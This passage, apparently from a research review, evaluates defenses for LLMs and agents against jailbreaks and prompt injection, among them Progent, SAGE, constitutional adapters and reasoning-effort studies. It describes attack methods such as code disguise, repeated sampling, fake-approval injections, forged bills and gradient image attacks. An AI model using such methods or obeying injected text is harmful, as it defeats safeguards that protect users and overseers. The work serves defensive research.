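*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, and blocks anything the rules don't allow. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Since that language model might read an injection, Progent checks its proposals with an SMT solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic. Let A(Q) be the set of tool calls that the rules Q allow. New rules Q′ take effect automatically only if

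A(Q′) ⊆ A(Q)

Any change that would allow something new needs approval. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail, which turns out to request a summary on Slack. Allowing the agent to use Slack requires approval, but later limiting its messages to one recipient does not. If another e-mail contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox, the model that writes the rules can't expand them to allow this without approval, even if the injection manipulates it.

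Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But in their main tests, the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% is an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover. When a careful person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval, so the review need not be a great burden.

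The proof shows that permissions can't grow unnoticed, but not that they were right to begin with. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that such a guarantee is only as good as the rules, which may be wrong or incomplete. Progent also doesn't cover harmful text or attacks that use actions the rules already permit. For this reason, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that tried to make the agent recommend a different legitimate hotel.

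### What the restrictions cost, and one adaptive test

An agent that can do less will also carry out fewer attacks, so these defenses need the same check for lost usefulness as a model that refuses too much. In the CaMeL paper, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without the defense, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The loss of usefulness was far greater on the weaker model used in AutoDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that their version of CaMeL reduced usefulness less on more capable models, which are presumably better at writing a complete plan in advance.

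Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026). They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The adaptive injection presented the forbidden action as a necessary step that already had approval, to try to get the model to add it to the rules. The study used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, each run three times. The figures are average percentages.

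| Setting | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The completion rates are for tasks under the standard attack. The adaptive attack on Progent did worse than the standard one, so, taken at face value, Progent keeps all of its apparent gain of 21.6 percentage points. But an adaptive attack that does worse is usually a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injection sound harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. The three runs agreed closely, but they repeated the same few tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how Progent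 would do on others.

With Progent, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks on Slack, so some attacks may have failed because the agent could do less. The banking results are better evidence, because attack success fell by nine tenths while the agent completed as many tasks as before. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules, a sensible choice because the test allowed the rules to expand. An attacker could also misuse actions the rules already allow. For instance, an agent that pays bills needs permission to send money, and a forged bill could supply the attacker's account number. Progent checks the details of a payment but, unlike CaMeL, doesn't track where those details came from. Narisetty and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but they name it as their next experiment.

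## Experiments that change one part of a defense

A re-attack measures how much protection a defense keeps, but it doesn't show which part of the defense provides that protection. To find out, experimenters change one part and leave the target model, the attack and the judge unchanged. They also write down beforehand what each explanation predicts, since people can fit almost any result to a favored explanation afterwards.

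A think-first defense is a wrapper that tells the model to consider whether a request is harmful before answering it. If the protection comes from the words about safety, a sham control, meaning a similar wrapper without those words, should lose most of it. The sham should protect about as well as the original if the wrapper only disturbs stored attacks.

In a wording change, the experimenter rephrases the instruction without changing its meaning. A model that responds to the instruction's meaning should behave in much the same way for any clear version of it. Large differences in behavior would suggest that the protection depends on one particular string of words, as a suffix attack does.

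A factorial experiment changes two things in every combination. With two versions of each there are four attack success rates. If S₁₀ is the rate with only the first change, S₀₁ the rate with only the second, S₁₁ the rate with both and S₀₀ the rate with neither, the interaction is

(S₁₁ − S₀₁) − (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

A value near zero means the two effects add up, while a large value means one change matters mainly when the other is present.

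Using the same judge throughout doesn't help if the change affects the style of the answers and the judge responds to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) concluded that models that judge safety are not robust to features such as an apology or a longer wording of the same answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) includes a sham control for the judge. It pairs each harmful request with a short refusal and with a refusal padded with empty text, then gives both versions to the same judge.

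### A rule that nobody can misjudge

Kim and colleagues designed their "purple" experiments to test how well a defense enforces its rule. They divide every defense into a definition of forbidden output and a way of enforcing it, and when a defense against real harm fails, either may be at fault. In these experiments, an output is forbidden if it contains the word "purple", so the definition can't be wrong and every failure comes from enforcement.

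Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions likely to bring up a particular word, and trained three small open models to avoid it. With the better of two training methods, the models avoided the word on all 285 test questions. Suffixes added to the questions undid this, so they trained the models further on ten of those suffixes. The retrained models blocked every attack that used ten new suffixes from the same source, but they blocked only 8.7%, 0.0% and 7.7% of attacks when the search for suffixes was run again on them. A paraphrasing step blocked at least 99.6% of attacks that used the stored suffixes, but only between 10.2% and 37.5% after the attack was adapted to make the paraphraser copy the suffix.

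A vague definition of harm cannot explain these failures. But it may be unusually hard to train a model to follow this rule, because the rule forbids the correct answer to ordinary questions, such as what color red and blue make. A model might learn to refuse dangerous requests more reliably than it learns to avoid a harmless word.

Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with perfect enforcement and an imperfect definition. The DecodingTrust benchmark counts an output as toxic if an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rates it above 0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same scorer as an output filter. The toxicity rates of five models fell from between 32.0% and 92.1% to zero, and the models did as well as before on a reading test. Because the filter and the benchmark used the same definition of harm, the result is not evidence that the definition is good.

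### A wrapper that asks the model to check first

SAGE, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a wrapper that lets the model decide what counts as harmful. It tells the model to analyze the meaning and structure of each request, refuse if it finds anything harmful, and otherwise help. Its developers reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested SAGE on 100 HarmBench tasks, with 100 attempts at each task in every condition. They combined two published attacks. Best-of-N repeatedly sends a request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization. The other attack disguises the request as a programming task, and testers normally try it once. The combined attack sends the disguised request 100 times and relies on randomness in the model's responses. The table shows percentages with SAGE in place. The first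 column of figures is a rate per attempt, and the other three give coverage.

| Model | Disguise, one attempt | Character changes, 100 attempts | Disguise, 100 attempts | Same, usable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.69 | 3 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the combined result as 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts. That ratio overstates how surprising the combination is, because one of the parts is a success rate for a single attempt. If each attempt with the disguise had an independent 4.69% chance of success, 100 attempts would break about 99% of tasks. The same calculation gives 83% for Qwen and 20% for Gemma. The measured coverage is lower in all three cases, so repeating the disguised attempts is enough to explain the combined result.

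For the last column, a model graded each successful answer as empty scaffolding, general description or specific, usable help, and a task counts only if at least one answer reached the top grade. On Llama, 53% of the successes were scaffolding. The 95% intervals for these stricter counts are 13 to 28 tasks on Llama, 3 to 13 on Qwen and 0 to 3 on Gemma. So SAGE clearly failed on Llama, but there is hardly any evidence that the attack got usable help from Gemma. About the same share of successes against three undefended models were usable, so SAGE did not seem to make the answers that got through less useful.

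SAGE also provided some protection. Without it, the repeated disguise broke 95% to 97% of tasks on these models. SAGE lowered that share by 28 points on Llama, 74 on Qwen and 82 on Gemma. But nobody had searched for an attack fitted to SAGE, so these figures are upper limits on the protection that would remain against one.

### How a good average hides poor coverage

On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts with the disguise, and LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%. But attackers who could try 100 times broke 12 tasks with SAGE and 10 with the classifier.

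Fewer attempts succeeded against SAGE than against the classifier, but they covered more tasks because they were less concentrated. About 23 of the 10,000 attempts against SAGE succeeded, spread over 12 tasks at roughly two per task. About 444 succeeded against the classifier, but on only 10 tasks, at roughly 44 per task. An attacker needs only one success per task, so further successes on the same task don't increase coverage.

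To report coverage for smaller budgets, Zhang and colleagues used an exact formula. If k of M stored attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that a random N of them include a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Coverage is the average of this over all tasks.

Semantic Smoothing shows the same problem on a larger scale. On Llama, it cut the success rate per attempt from 50% to 33% but reduced coverage only from 95% to 93%. The real defense would probably have done no better, because the internal judge in this test had the unfair advantage of seeing the request without its disguise.

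Coverage has weaknesses too. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with a different random seed, SAGE's coverage fell from 15% to 8%, though the rate per attempt barely changed. With so few successes, the number of tasks they cover depends on chance. The attempts must also differ. In an early version of the study, the disguised prompt never changed and the model always chose its most probable next token, so the 100 attempts were the same attempt repeated. Each response looked normal, and the researchers found the error only when they counted the distinct prompts. They then reran everything with random sampling, and recommend that testers report how many of the N responses differ.

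### Disguise or variation

Best-of-N uses plain requests and changes the prompt every time, while the combined attack uses a disguise and sends the same prompt every time. Because the attacks differ in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference defeats SAGE. Zhang and colleagues therefore added conditions on Llama-3.1-8B, one with a plain request that stayed the same and one with a disguised request that varied through paraphrasing. The table shows how many of 100 tasks were broken in each condition.

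| Request | Prompt across attempts | No defense | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Paraphrased | 69 | not run | 52 |
| Disguised | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Disguised | Paraphrased | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Adding the disguise raised SAGE's losses from 7 tasks to 67. Varying the disguised prompt raised them only from 67 to 74, which could be due to chance. The classifier was weaker against varied prompts than against the disguise. Varying the disguised prompt raised its losses from 13 to 57, while adding the disguise to varied prompts raised them only from 52 to 57, which could also be due to chance.

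For the classifier, results are available for all four combinations, and the interaction is (57 − 52) − (13 − 5) = −3, so the two effects are roughly additive. For SAGE, nobody ran the paraphrased plain requests, so the interaction is unknown. The nearest substitute is Best-of-N, which broke 3 tasks.

The disguise also made the attack stronger against the undefended model, but that doesn't fully explain SAGE's losses. SAGE reduced the number of broken tasks from 52 to 7 for plain requests (87%) and from 95 to 67 for disguised ones (29%), so the wrapper evidently helped much less when the request arrived as code. These results also rule out the idea that any request would get through SAGE if the attacker repeated it often enough.

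A classifier's only input is the prompt, so an attacker who repeats one prompt gets the same verdict nearly every time. Changing the prompt helps only if it changes something that the classifier responds to. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases of each task's request with 100 versions that had random character changes. At least one paraphrase got past LlamaGuard-3 on 86 tasks, and at least one version with character changes did on 53. Against another classifier, WildGuard, paraphrases succeeded on 67 tasks and character changes on 93. The researchers had predicted that paraphrases would do better against both classifiers, and they reported that the prediction failed for WildGuard.

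### A verdict that changes with each attempt

With SAGE, the model judges the request and answers it in a single response. The verdict is sampled along with the rest of the text, so an attacker who repeats a request gets a new verdict each time. SelfDefend uses a separate model to make a similar judgment, and that model always gives its most probable answer.

To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues lowered the target model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, from 1 to 0. At 0, repeated attempts with the same prompt give almost identical responses. The table shows the number of tasks broken, out of 100, at each temperature. The last two columns show how much more coverage fell, in relative terms, with a defense than without one.

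| Model | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend | Extra fall, SAGE (points) | Extra fall, SelfDefend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 | 59 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 | 76 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 | 82 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 | 29 | 2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, coverage against SAGE fell by 43/59, or 73%, while coverage without a defense fell by 14%, so the extra fall was 59 percentage points. (SAGE's results at temperature 1 differ slightly from those in the first table because Zhang and colleagues had corrected an error in the disguise.) The difference between SAGE and SelfDefend is clear on the three smaller models but could be due to chance on the largest.

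A third defense, LLM Self Defense, has the target model check its own finished answer in a separate call. Its extra falls were 38, 23 and 8 points on the three smaller models, all well below SAGE's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the check from the answer.

That is sensible advice, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the size of the differences suggests. Lowering the temperature removes randomness from the whole response, not just from the verdict, so the attacker effectively has only one attempt. Any defense that leaves each attempt a small chance of success will then look far stronger, while an undefended model that fails on half of all attempts will change much less. A wrapper that confused the model without producing a verdict could therefore show the same pattern as SAGE. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured sensitivity to temperature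 and did not isolate its cause.

A cleaner test would run SAGE's check as a separate call to the same model, with the check at temperature 0 and the answer at temperature 1. Only the position and randomness of the verdict would then change. Running SAGE at temperature 0 probably wouldn't be a lasting fix, because attackers can still get varied outputs by rewording the prompt.

### Two rewordings that made the wrapper worse

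With SAGE, Qwen and Gemma opened 97.3% of their responses to the disguised requests with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33.3%. Llama often treated the analysis as the task and wrote it out at length, without refusing or helping. Zhang and colleagues thought the attacks succeeded through these undecided responses, and that forcing the model to decide would prevent this.

They wrote two variants of the wrapper. One kept the analysis but required a verdict of harmful or safe at the end. The other asked for the verdict without any analysis. Before running the test, they recorded a prediction that both would make SAGE stronger. The table shows how many of 100 tasks were broken, so lower is better for the defense.

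| Model | Published wrapper | Analysis, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 83 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 86 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 37 | 64 |

Both variants did worse than SAGE on all four models. The smallest difference, 2 tasks, is negligible, but several are very large. The researchers had recorded the opposite prediction, so they are unlikely to have chosen the variants to suit their conclusion. They infer that SAGE works by letting the model deliberate freely, and that telling the model how to end its deliberation weakens the defense.

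This explanation fits the verdict-only variant well, since that variant removes the deliberation, but it fits the other variant less well. On Qwen, the wrapper that kept the full analysis lost 19 more tasks than the one with no analysis. If the analysis made the defense work, we would expect the reverse. Zhang and colleagues would reply that requiring a verdict spoils the analysis. That is possible, but the same reasoning could explain almost any failed variant as a constraint on deliberation.

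A simpler reading is that SAGE is sensitive to its exact wording. Its developers presumably chose a version that worked, and most changes to a well-chosen prompt make it worse. The required verdict may also do harm, because a model that has written that a request is safe is committed to helping. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) discusses some work suggesting that, on easy problems, later reasoning partly justifies an answer the model has already reached. If that happens here, the analysis might matter less than it appears to.

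An experimenter could separate these readings by writing ten wrappers that all ask for free analysis and never demand a verdict. If coverage stayed near the published version's, the case for deliberation would be much stronger. If it ranged from 22% to 86%, as it did across the three wrappers on Qwen, exact wording would be the better explanation.

Intention Analysis, a related defense, was more stable when its prompts were reworded. It has the model identify the purpose of a request and use that analysis when it answers. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes one-prompt and two-prompt versions. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), three differently worded sets of prompts reduced attack success by large and similar amounts on a collection of existing attacks. So not every defense that has the model analyze a request before answering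 depends on exact wording. But all three sets asked about intention and were tested on existing attacks, so their similar results don't show whether the subject of the analysis mattered.

The results count against the idea that SAGE works only by putting extra text around the request, because all three wrappers did that but protected Qwen very unequally. The results don't rule out over-refusal, because Zhang and colleagues sent no harmless requests. The exact effect sizes are also uncertain. Their judge had been checked against only one person's labels, on 100 older responses, none from repeated attacks. When they scored the same responses with WildGuard, coverage under SAGE changed from 67% to 72% on Llama, from 22% to 12% on Qwen and from 15% to 25% on Gemma.

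### The missing sham control

There appears to be no published sham control for a think-first jailbreak defense. The two variants of SAGE don't qualify because both still tell the model to look for harm.

A sham version of SAGE could ask for an equally long two-stage analysis of the request's grammar and layout. But SAGE also tells the model to refuse harmful requests. A sham without this instruction would differ from SAGE in two ways, while including it would give the sham some of SAGE's real content. A factorial design solves this by testing each kind of analysis with and without the instruction, which produces four wrappers. The experimenter should also check that the model writes about as much in each condition, as in experiments on reasoning length, and send harmless requests through all four wrappers.

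*LongSafety* (2025) compared how safely four models responded to 400 instructions with no surrounding text, random words, text from an unrelated case, or the original relevant text. The three added texts were the same length for each instruction. All four models were least safe with the relevant text, while random words and unrelated text gave results similar to each other. Length alone therefore can't explain why the relevant text was worse. The experiment didn't involve a defense, but a tester could use the same comparison for a wrapper.

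Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used random text to study few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples. These made the prompts five to eight times as long. To see how much of the effect came from length, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of equal length and compared the model's internal states. If h₀ is the state with no examples and h₁ the state with added text, the shift is

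shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

Subtracting the shift from random text from the shift from real examples estimates the effect of content. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with real examples and 0.252 with random text, which is 79% as large. For Granite 8B, the shifts were 0.610 and 0.087, or 14%. Without the random-text control, both models would seem to have responded strongly to the examples.

The control also changed the conclusion. The total shift correlated only weakly (0.20) with whether examples improved a model's accuracy at classifying news. The part of the shift attributed to content correlated more strongly (0.65), though that figure comes from ten models and drops to 0.50 without Granite.

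Ovcharov points out that random text is a crude sham because it differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as meaning. Subtracting the shifts is also only approximate, since two texts can move the internal state equally far in different directions. Ordinary sentences on another subject would be a closer match for a safety wrapper. Shuffling the wrapper's words would keep its vocabulary but remove the instruction, which could show whether words like "harmful" are enough to make a model more cautious.

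### A control that was not neutral

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used a full sham control for a training-based defense. They trained small add-ons, which adjust a model's weights or internal states, on about 18,000 synthetic stories and advice conversations based on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For the control, they used a nearly identical process to produce as many texts from an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook covered topics such as thoroughness and correcting mistakes, but not ethics, harm or AI. Neither collection contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

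The two add-ons should have protected the model equally if only the texts' style mattered, and the control should have had no effect if only the constitution's content did. The table shows results for weight-adjusting add-ons on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns give the change in attack success in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Stored attack | Attack success with no add-on (%) | Constitution add-on | Control add-on |
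|---|---|---|---|
| Request put in the past tense | 35.2 | −30.5 | −20.9 |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 24.7 | −22.5 | +9.8 |
| Request nested in an innocent task | 23.6 | −21.2 | +22.5 |
| Templates aimed at refusals | 56.0 | −53.4 | +39.6 |

The control made the model easier to break with three of the attacks. This fits earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. It is also good evidence that the constitution's content had a protective effect, because the style of the texts alone made the model more vulnerable. Against the past-tense attack, though, the control provided about two thirds of the 30.5 points of protection, all of which a developer without a control would have credited to the constitution.

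If a sham defense makes the model fail more often, subtracting the real defense's failure rate from the sham's overstates the real defense's benefit. For the templates in the last row, the constitution add-on beat the sham by 93 points, but the undefended model failed only 56% of the time, so no defense could have lowered its failure rate by more than 56 points. Testers need to report how the real defense and the sham each compare with no defense, as well as with each other.

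Lowet and Kurzeja also made a third defense by subtracting the control add-on from the constitution add-on. Against attacks spread over several messages, it raised the share of attacks blocked by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the constitution add-on alone. The control might have learned the opposite of refusal, in which case subtracting it would add refusal back. To test this, they applied only the control, in reverse. That weakened the model's defenses too, which is evidence against this explanation.

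The combined defense still increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, so over-refusal may explain some of its success. The control was also not perfectly matched, because Lowet and Kurzeja used constitution texts to decide when to stop training both kinds of add-on. All the control runs stopped early, while the constitution runs continued to the limit. They also didn't test attackers who can search for weaknesses in the add-on.

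In their last control, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of padding, taken from a 1908 book on the history of horses, between a written safety instruction and the attack. As the padding grew, the instruction helped less, and eventually the model did worse than it did with the same padding and no instruction. The add-ons, which act on every token, kept working.

The padding also affected the undefended model, which blocked 44.8% of the attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens about horses, and 35.9% with 65,536 tokens. These figures are for the refusal templates only. Lowet and Kurzeja left out the other three attacks because padding alone changed their success rates so much that comparisons were hard to interpret.

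## Experiments that vary how much a model reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can often control how long this reasoning is. Varying its length can test the idea behind think-first defenses without changing the prompt. If a model resists attacks because it uses those steps to check requests against its safety rules, longer reasoning should make it harder to attack, even after an attacker re-tunes the attack.

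Longer reasoning could also produce a distribution-shift artifact. GCG optimizes its suffixes for the opening of the answer, so they may fail if the model first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, whatever that reasoning is about.

### Training a model to consult its rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models. It has four steps:

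1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give a reasoning model safety-related requests together with the relevant rules. Collect its chains of thought and answers, and filter them with a second model that also has the rules.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Improve the reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the answers.

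OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and other leading models on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful questions and known jailbreaks, and on XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests. It reported that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones, so over-refusal is unlikely to explain the safety gain.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning was responsible, since o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways and the jailbreaks were stored attacks. OpenAI also published a chain of thought in which o1 decodes a disguised request, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. The reasoning looks like a check of the request against the policy, but the refusal may have been determined before the reasoning began. A better experiment would use the same model and change only how much it reasons.

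### One model at different levels of effort

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. They didn't train the models against the attacks, and they added no defensive prompts except in the image tests. Many of the tests used an artificial rule. The model had to solve a math problem and ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result, so success was as clearly defined as with the rule against "purple".

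| Attack | Fitted to the o1 models? | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behavior, math problems | No | Success falls toward zero |
| Published jailbreaks, harmful questions | No | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Apparently not | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| Altered photographs | No, fitted to other models | Errors fall a little, then level off |
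| Attacking model that learns from its failures, math problems | Yes | Success falls toward zero |
| The same attacking model, harmful questions | Yes | Little or no effect |
| Input vectors fitted with gradients, math problems | Yes | Success falls on nearly all tasks |
| Human testers, forbidden content | Yes | Testers need more attempts |

The results for attacks not fitted to o1 could contain a large artifact, so the fitted attacks on math problems are better evidence. The attacking model had up to 25 attempts and received a description of each failure. For the gradient attack, Zaremba and colleagues optimized the numerical vectors that represent the attacker's text, using chains of thought sampled at several levels of effort. Ordinary customers can't enter such vectors. With enough vectors, the attack succeeded almost every time. At a given attack strength, though, more reasoning usually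 helped the defender.

The results for the attacking model may have a flaw. The plots show how much computation the defender used over a series of attempts that ended at the first success. If that figure is a total, any series the attacker won early would show little computation just because it had few attempts.

As the models reasoned more, attack success sometimes rose before it fell. The attacker wanted them to give seven times the correct answer. With very little reasoning they often failed to do this, apparently because, like the weakest agents in AgentDojo, they weren't capable enough.

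### Harmful questions with stored and adapted attacks

For harmful questions, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of attack. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 questions with 35 published jailbreaks and averaged the worst tenth of the responses to each question, which imitates an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with reasoning effort. But when an attacking model wrote its own prompts, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of effort.

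A gain against stored attacks that disappears against adapted ones is consistent with an artifact, but Zaremba and colleagues offer another explanation. Their attacking model only had to get information relevant to the original question, and it usually tried removing the harmful intent early on. It turned one dangerous request into a general question about online privacy. Answering that question may not break OpenAI's policy, but the automatic grader could still count the answer as a successful attack. If the policy allows an answer, a model that checked the rules perfectly would give one, however long it reasoned.

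This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and almost any failure on realistic requests could be blamed on ambiguity. Expert judges who know the policy could settle whether the explanation is right by grading the same responses. Zaremba and colleagues did use such judges in their test with human attackers.

### Forty testers who didn't know the setting

In that test, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, looking for prompts that produced any of four kinds of forbidden content. The levels came in random order, and the attackers didn't know which one they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels. The third column of the table is the inverse of the second.

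| Effort level | Average attempts per success | Implied success per attempt (%) | Success of prompts found at other levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 36 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 21 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 4.4 | 19 |

This is the study's best evidence that reasoning helps against real misuse, because the testers adapted their attacks to each level and experts judged the results. If the lowest level is treated as the undefended system, the highest level has a retained gain of about 4.7 percentage points per attempt. Each level had only 20 successes, so the evidence for this difference is moderate, and levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable.

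The last column probably exaggerates the benefit of more reasoning. At the lowest reasoning level, the model faced only prompts that had worked at higher levels, while at the highest level it faced only prompts that had worked at lower ones. If a prompt must be stronger to work at a higher level, the test was harder at the lowest level.

An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and raised attack success, though it worked less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning, but extra reasoning adds little protection if an attacker can prevent it.

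At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. It's also possible that difficult attacks cause both the long reasoning and the failures. The experimenters controlled only the effort setting, so comparing long and short reasoning within one setting can't show the effect of length itself.

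### When the model misreads the input

Reasoning helped much less with altered photographs. Zaremba and colleagues used images from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to mislead other models. An image-capable version of o1 misclassified 46% of them, and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of reasoning reported. Nobody had tailored the images to o1, so an attacker who did would probably have fooled it more often.

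McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that reasoning can't help much if the attack has already corrupted what the model perceives. In one of their tests, other models described altered images and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the images from those descriptions. A model with no protection described a coot, a water bird, as a person swimming, and Claude could not have identified the bird from that description however long it reasoned.

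The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that extra computation during inference improves robustness more when the components of the attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Adversarial training makes altered images more familiar to the model, so it should allow the model to follow protective instructions even when an image has been attacked.

The experiment used three related models that accept images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had light adversarial training on the component that processes images, and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training throughout its training on images and instructions. Under attack, their average scores on four tests were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

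### An instruction that helps only a robust model

In the main experiment, the models had to describe a picture of baseball players that also contained an injected message. A gradient search altered the image to make a model repeat the message. The protective instruction told the models to ignore text in the image and describe only the rest. These models don't write a chain of thought, so the experiment tests whether they can use a safety rule under attack, not whether reasoning helps.

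The table shows the attacker's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the message. A higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

| Model | Step 100, no instruction | Step 100, instruction | Step 300, no instruction | Step 300, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

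For Delta2, the instruction raised the loss at step 100 by 7.7, making the message at least 2,200 times less likely. The search ran separately with and without the instruction, so this benefit remained even when that method re-tuned the attack. For LLaVA, the instruction made the attack easier. Each figure averages only two runs. Delta2 also resisted the attack without the instruction, so the benefit appears in the loss but not in the attack success rate.

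McDonald and colleagues had already started each model's reply with a correct description of the picture, so the model could obey the instruction by stopping there. This controlled for the presence of compliant text. If such text alone protected a model, LLaVA should have benefited too.

They also replaced the description with random tokens of the same length, which makes the test on Delta2 a factorial experiment. At step 100, the instruction raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 with the description but only from 11.4 to 12.5 with random tokens. The interaction is (21.2 − 13.5) − (12.5 − 11.4) = 6.6, so most of the benefit required both the instruction and a reply that already followed it.

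Without a prepared reply, the instruction didn't make any of the models more robust. That limits the practical value of the result, because a developer can't normally begin a reply with the correct answer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the instruction and the description together made Delta2 more likely to stop. The experiment shows that a robust model can use a rule that a fragile one can't, but it falls well short of showing that the model checks requests.

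### Repeating the rule, and reasoning step by step

McDonald and colleagues then varied the amount of computation by including a written statement with the image up to five times. They asked the model about an object's shape, color or texture and told it to trust the statement over the image if the two disagreed. When the attacker could make the largest image changes allowed, it needed an average of 25.4 steps to beat Delta2 with no statement, 50.8 with one and 63.2 with five. For LLaVA, the average stayed between 6 and 8. FARE showed a clearer benefit when the attacker could make only smaller changes, as the hypothesis predicts.

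But the statement gave the model the correct answer, so the model only had to trust it. Extra text of any kind may also have helped. In a control on a single image, random tokens replaced the statement, and the number of steps needed against Delta2 rose from 15.5 to between 18 and 37.5. The instruction to trust the text apparently remained in the prompt, so the random tokens may not account for the whole rise. The rise was smaller and less regular than with real statements, as McDonald and colleagues say, but it was not negligible.

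The Attack-Bard images gave a more direct test of reasoning. The models classified each image either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent. The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30.

| Model | Original images, immediate | Original images, reasoning | Altered images, immediate | Altered images, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
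| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
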